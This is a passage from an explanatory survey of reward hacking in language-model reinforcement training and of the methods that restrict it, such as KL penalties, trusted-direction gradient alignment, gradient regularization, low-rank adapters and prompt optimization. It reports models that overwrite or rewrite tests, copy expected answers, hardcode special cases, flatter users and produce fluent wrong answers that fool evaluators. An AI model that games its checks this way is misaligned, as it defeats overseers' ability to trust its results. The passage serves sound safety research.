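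Suppose a reference policy cheats 1.2% of the time, as often as those training examples, and a puzzle is too hard for it to solve honestly. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and an honest failure earns 0. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty cheats on 99.6% of its attempts. β has to exceed about 0.23 to keep cheating below half of attempts.

Removing the cheating examples before the imitation stage worked much better. The same model then hardly cheated during reward training, and its true score reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This filtering changed the learned set itself rather than how far a policy could move from it. But clean data is not always enough, since two models learned to cheat without training on any of o4-mini's examples. Llama 3.1-8B resisted learning to cheat even after training on them.

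The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language-model monitor flagged as cheating rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after reward training. The model cheated on these problems by copying expected answers from the visible tests into its code, whereas on the puzzles it had rewritten the test. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that models learn a general tendency to exploit the proxy rather than one particular method.

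Public training data contains such examples. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined solutions used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B to repair software. Each had passed its tests, so its proxy score was perfect. Rajan ran 873 of them and compared each one's behavior with that of a trusted repair. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently on an input that the problem description covered, and a language-model reviewer classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong. Based on two further model reviews, the plausible range is about 6% to 11%.

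One wrong repair added a special case for the exact position in a nested list that the test checked. Another matched the test's random numbers to answers in a stored table. Many others were ordinary incomplete fixes, so the 6.9% is not a rate of deliberate cheating. There is also no before-and-after comparison. But a model trained on these examples has wrong repairs in its learned set, so a later penalty for leaving that set would not discourage them.

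Wrong repairs are less common on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. In Rajan's review of 1,344 passing solutions from its leaderboard, a model judged 12 to be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that Anthropic's more capable reasoning models cheated less, although they may instead cheat on harder tasks. o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more often on nine ambiguous problems than on clear ones.

### Does natural text hide the error?

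Readers can easily reject gibberish, but they may accept a fluent wrong answer. Suppose an unrestricted policy gives 100 wrong answers, 90 of them gibberish, while a restricted one gives 40, all fluent. If readers catch all the gibberish and half of the fluent errors, they miss 5 errors from the unrestricted policy and 20 from the restricted one. The restricted policy makes fewer mistakes but misleads people more often. It may still be the better product, since a chatbot that mostly writes gibberish is useless.

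Studies of image reconstruction give direct evidence for part of this. Experts could not tell HalluGen's altered brain scans from ordinary ones, and readers needed the original photographs to see most differences between reconstructed faces. In language, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved wrong answers more often when they came from the trained model. Evaluators spent slightly longer on that model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors.

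That does not isolate the effect of the restriction, because both models wrote fluent text. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the errors misled people far less often, so the original reward had apparently selected for convincing errors. A direct test would be to train two policies on the same flawed reward, one with a KL penalty and one without, and compare how many errors readers miss. None of these experiments did that. Evidence from images reasonably suggests that a restriction makes the remaining errors harder to see, but the size of the effect in language is unknown.

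Developers may be able to detect some hidden errors by comparing what a model tells users with its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same facts. In the shop experiment, Liang and colleagues asked the model such questions and found that training changed its claims to users much more than its multiple-choice answers. This comparison would miss any error that the model also makes in the multiple-choice test.

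### Reward errors that are harmless or useful

A flaw in the reward does not always make behavior worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by how they affect *policy gradient* training. This is the usual training method, and it makes outputs more likely when their reward is above the policy's current average and less likely when it is below.

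An error is usually benign if the output still scores below the starting average. If a flattering falsehood deserves −1 and the reward model gives it −0.5, but the average response scores 0, training will still tend to discourage it. An error on an output that the starting policy almost never produces is also benign for a while, because such outputs contribute little to each update, even with perfect information about the reward. But the probability below which an error is guaranteed to be benign shrinks exponentially as training continues.

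Errors in the proxy do harm when they make a bad output score higher than the best one. A bad output with a middling score can also do harm if the starting policy produces it often, because the policy may converge on it and take a very long time to improve.

For the same reason, underrating a mediocre answer can help. Suppose a policy produces a mediocre answer worth 0.8 in 10% of cases, an excellent one worth 1 in 1%, and answers worth −1 otherwise. Its average reward is −0.8. In the simplest version of the model, the push toward an answer equals its probability times its advantage over the average, which is 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.018 for the excellent one. Training therefore at first favors the mediocre answer almost nine times as strongly. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves toward the excellent one instead.

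Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model, it could end up learning only that one if it got half credit for following each, but it could learn both if it got credit only for following both together.

The theory covers a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. When the researchers used it to predict which of 13 reward models would train a better chatbot, its measures were usually better predictors than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to errors on improbable outputs did not consistently help. The classification explains why some shared biases do no damage, but it is not yet a reliable way to identify them.

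### Correcting a common exploit

Common exploits are at least easy for developers to find. If one response in ten is flattering, 100 samples contain about ten examples. An exploit that occurs once in a million responses would take about a million samples to find.

Finding examples helps only if someone labels them correctly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because people who compare two responses tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user. More comparisons of this kind would measure the bias more precisely without removing it. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, too, the bias survives even with unlimited data. This argument doesn't rule out using a different check, since it applies only to relying on the same comparisons.

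Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if the reward already favors correction. In the example where agreement earns β more, the penalty is β, and a starting rate of 10% stays at 10%. Lowering the rate takes a larger penalty. The method also needs a detector that recognizes agreement, including implied agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

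Code can be checked more firmly because developers can run it. For 55 of the 60 wrong repairs in the SWE-agent data, Rajan's system wrote a new test that the trusted repair passed and the wrong one failed. The trusted repair was essential because, in an earlier trial on another set of tasks, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct solution.

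## Language models: limiting the directions in which training can change the weights

Developers can't write a test for an exploit they haven't found, but they can limit how training changes a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. This could reduce cheating if learning to cheat requires different changes from learning the task.

Limiting the directions in which the weights can change doesn't guarantee that a model's outputs stay close to those of a reference policy. Suppose a model begins its reply with a certain token once in a million times, and training may change only one number, b, which the model adds to that token's score. Adding b multiplies the token's odds by e^b, so b = 20 raises its probability to 99.8%. Only one weight has changed, but the KL divergence is about 13.8 nats. Conversely, swapping two units inside a layer, along with all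 their connections, changes thousands of weights but leaves every output the same.

### Trusted directions from a clean run

Each layer of a language model uses weight matrices to turn one list of numbers into another. *Singular value decomposition* splits the change that training makes to a matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input pattern v that triggers it, a direction u in which it moves the output, and a strength σ. The strongest piece comes first, and the number of pieces is the *rank* of the change. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the strongest piece alone, scaled up to the size of the whole change, accounts for most of what reward training adds to a model's reasoning.

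*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the main output direction at step 20 with the one at step 80 in each of two training runs. In the run without reward hacking, the average similarity was around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. In the run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity in some layers was below 0.1. This doesn't show that the change in direction caused the hacking, since learning any new behavior might change the direction.

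Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment (TDGA), tries to prevent the turn:

1. Train the model for a small number of steps to imitate clean examples.
2. Decompose the resulting change in each weight matrix and keep the K strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Begin reward training, and at each step calculate the gradient G, the change to the matrix that would raise the reward fastest.
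4. Replace G with UΛUᵀG before updating the weights.

Multiplying by Uᵀ and then U removes everything outside the K trusted directions. The matrix Λ scales what remains in each direction by that direction's share of the total strength.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, and the clean run changed the first with strength 3 and the second with strength 1. For some input, the reward gradient is (2, 4), which is larger for the second output. With K = 1, the method keeps (2, 0). With K = 2, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the result is (1.5, 1). Both outputs can now change, but the update is larger for the first, which the clean run changed more. TDGA therefore combines a hard restriction, which removes all but the K strongest directions, with a soft one, which scales the remaining directions in proportion to their strength.

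The restriction applies only to the output directions u and leaves the input patterns v free. Training can therefore still make a layer produce familiar output directions in response to different inputs, though it can't add new ones. An exploit that needs only this kind of change would be equivalent to on-set exploitation.

The restriction applies to the gradient, which can differ from the final weight change. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the update to each weight separately, which can turn the overall update away from the trusted directions.

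### Mathematics with a planted loophole

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 math problems with a loophole planted in the prompts. They used the reward with the loophole available as the proxy and measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. Ordinary training brought the proxy close to 0.9 within about 50 steps. The table gives the true reward. An epoch is one pass through the problems. SAM, like gradient regularization, is a training method that favors solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect.

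| Training | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| TDGA, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| TDGA, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| TDGA, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The scores after two epochs overstate how well the larger values of K prevent hacking. With 2,048 responses per step and eight responses per problem, two epochs take about 190 steps, and the runs with K = 5 and K = 10 avoided hacking only until about step 200. In these runs, the restriction delayed hacking but did not prevent it. With K = 1, the proxy had still not reached the hacking level by step 400.

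Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a model only about 2 to 4 points worse than the best TDGA models. But finding that peak requires the true reward, which developers usually lack. TDGA's advantage is that the stopping time matters much less, at least for the first two epochs.

Choosing K involves the same tradeoff that Bora and colleagues faced in choosing the size of a generator. Fewer directions leave less room for exploits, but also less room for useful changes that the clean run did not make. The experiment shows more clearly that fewer directions limit exploits than that they limit useful changes. The peak score rose from 0.522 to 0.541 as K increased, but on 1,498 held-out problems each score has a standard error of about 0.013, so the difference could easily be chance. Deng and colleagues report early success with updating the trusted directions during training.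 That would allow more learning, but the directions could drift toward an exploit, as LOL-BO's retrained latent space did.

#### Are the trusted directions special?

The work is a preliminary workshop paper that tests one small model and one loophole. It has no comparison with randomly chosen directions, which matters because any restriction that slows learning might also delay hacking. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, since the TDGA models did at least as well on the real task as ordinarily trained models ever did.

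Work on safety training gives a reason for caution. *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one and treats the difference as a safety direction. It then projects later training updates onto this direction to keep the model safe while it learns a new task. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such directions are specific to safety. The researchers trained models on math problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest alignment directions. Keeping these directions rather than random ones made the math training more effective, but it also made the harmful training more harmful.

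They also trained models on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples and removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but math accuracy fell faster. They concluded that constraining updates in this way "regulates the magnitude of behavioral change, but not its ethical nature".

TDGA takes its directions from clean examples of the task, so these directions may separate honest work from cheating better than general alignment directions do. But it needs examples that show the intended behavior, and a few of them may contain cheating, as in the *Countdown-Code* experiments. If the cheating examples influence the clean run strongly enough, TDGA's trusted directions will include the ones they produce.

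### Avoiding narrow peaks

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* allows changes in every direction but discourages steep ones. It starts from the idea that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy. A wrong answer with exactly the right odd formatting may fool a judge, for example, while a slightly different version does not. The method maximizes

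average proxy reward − γ × (length of its gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward falls by cx² at a distance x from a peak, so that the gradient has length 2cx. At a distance of 0.1, this is 0.2 for a broad peak with c = 1 and 20 for a narrow one with c = 100. The penalty near the narrow peak is therefore 10,000 times as large.

The paper tested this on school math problems, using a small language model with access to the correct answers as the judge. Without a restriction, training could produce a model that fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularization.

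In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, the same method only delayed the collapse. Differences in tuning may explain some of this, but a weakness described in the gradient regularization paper could also matter here. The penalty may favor an exploit that sits on a broad, flat peak, such as a loophole that earns high reward however the model words its answer. This problem did not appear in the paper's own experiments.

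### How few parameters does an exploit need?

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a common way to limit weight changes, freezes each weight matrix and trains a matrix of low rank r that is added to it. This limits how many directions the change can use, but unlike in TDGA, reward training determines which ones.

A very low rank can be enough to learn a task. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.3% on hard math problems, the same as rank 4, while rank 64 scored 73.1%. Ranks 128 and 256 scored below 5%, but either unstable training or exploitation could cause such a collapse. The comparison used a single random seed.

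Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, restricted training much further, to only 13 numbers. These numbers scale fixed random changes to the weight matrices, and many matrices share the same numbers. Training them raised a model's accuracy on school math problems from 76% to 91%. One explanation in the paper is that the model already contained the knowledge, and training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

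If that is right, a tiny update might also be enough to bring out unwanted behavior that the model is already capable of. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, while specifying a behavior with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits. The update could therefore hold enough information to specify an exploit that rare, although these particular 13 numbers might be unable to produce it. Morris and colleagues rewarded exact correct answers and did not deliberately add a loophole. No one seems to have tested whether training so few weights is enough for a model to learn an exploit.

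In the closest case, *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall froze a code-writing language model and trained a separate controller of about 7,000 parameters to choose the next action, such as running the tests or stopping. Their hand-designed reward gave credit for intermediate steps. The controller trained on this reward ran tests in 31% of its actions and stopped in 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for a controller whose reward took costs into account. None of its programs passed the held-out tests in any of five runs. Because the language model was frozen, the exploit consisted entirely of the controller's poor choices of action.

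Larger adapters can learn to cheat. Reward training with a rank-32 adapter taught Qwen3-4B to overwrite the function that tested its code. After 200 steps, it did this on about 79% of new problems, up from almost none. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a setup in which training a rank-1 adapter on bad advice makes a model misbehave broadly, though it questions how robust this effect is. That training used imitation instead of a reward, so it shows what behavior a rank-1 change can encode but not whether reward training would find such a change.

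*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses an adapter's ability to store an exploit. It trains two adapters and uses a monitor to direct what the model learns from cheating into one of them. With both adapters, the model wrote trivial tests to get its reward in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers removed the adapter meant for cheating, the rate of all kinds of hacking fell almost to zero. This protection depends on a monitor that recognizes some of the cheating, as well as on the adapter's limited size.

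#### Exploits that work on one problem or on all of them

The kind of exploit may matter more than the number of parameters. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate fixed.

When a wrong answer earns a reward on one problem, shared weights tend to make it more likely on the others. If the checker rejects it there, training makes it less likely again. At the start, 12.8% of the rewarded answers were wrong. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted a different wrong answer on each problem, but averaged 16.0% when it accepted the same one on all of them. The ten runs in that average ranged from 2% to 56%, so the rise is uncertain, but at three times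 the learning rate all ten runs ended well above where they started. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made no difference.

This suggests that a low-rank update should be better at blocking exploits specific to one problem, such as memorized answers, than at blocking exploits that work on every problem. Nobody has tested this by varying the rank of the update within a single experiment.

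Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. Every ten training steps, they discarded all but the strongest component of the accumulated weight change. The final training reward was much lower than in ordinary training, but accuracy on new problems differed only slightly. Much of the extra reward in ordinary training therefore brought little real improvement, which is a mild form of proxy exploitation.

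The discarded pieces had some use, however. When Ye and colleagues kept only the strongest piece of the change in five finished models, four lost about 4 points on a safety test, and most also lost general knowledge. The fifth improved by 21 points, but it was the only one whose training had also included imitation. Like representation error, these losses come from excluding useful changes.

### Learned actions instead of tokens

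Developers can also freeze the part of a model that writes text and train only a part that steers it. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) first train a model on ordinary text and images to summarize each step of writing as one of 128 *latent actions*. During reward training, a policy picks an action at each step, and a frozen network turns it into the next token. The policy chooses among 128 actions instead of about 152,000 tokens.

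The policy still has a great deal of freedom, since a 200-token reply allows about 10^421 sequences of actions. Because the actions come from ordinary text, they can presumably combine into flattery or a confident falsehood. The method scored 4% higher on average than training on tokens directly, but a language model judged the results, so the scores do not show whether the policy exploited its reward less. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia et al., 2025) reports that a similar method improved performance on agent tasks without damaging the original model's abilities, whereas the baseline did damage them. This suggests that the frozen network preserves what the model already knew, which is a different benefit from protecting against a flawed reward.

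### Changing the instructions instead of the weights

*Prompt optimization* does not change the weights. Instead, a language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another model, keeping changes that raise the reward. The search is therefore limited to strategies that instructions can bring out. Exploitation is still possible, but the exploit can be readable in the instructions.

For example, one flawed reward favored agreeing with false beliefs when the user had trusted AI advice in the past, and correcting them when the user had been skeptical. An optimizer called GEPA produced a prompt that told the model to check the user's history and then either debunk or confirm the belief. In tests with three such rewards, prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually described the exploit in plain English. Models that learned to exploit the reward through weight changes mentioned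 the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning.

A developer can then delete the instructions that exploit the proxy and keep the useful ones. In these tests, this generally reduced exploitation and improved true performance. It would be much harder to find the same strategy in billions of weights and remove it.

The restriction has drawbacks here too. In two of the three tests, training the weights achieved more reward than any optimized prompt, possibly because some strategies are hard to put into words. A readable prompt can also omit an exploit that the model uses without being told to, since mentioning it would not increase the reward. Even after a developer edits the prompt to remove an exploit, the remaining text sometimes elicits it indirectly, so the developer has to test the edited prompt as well as read it.
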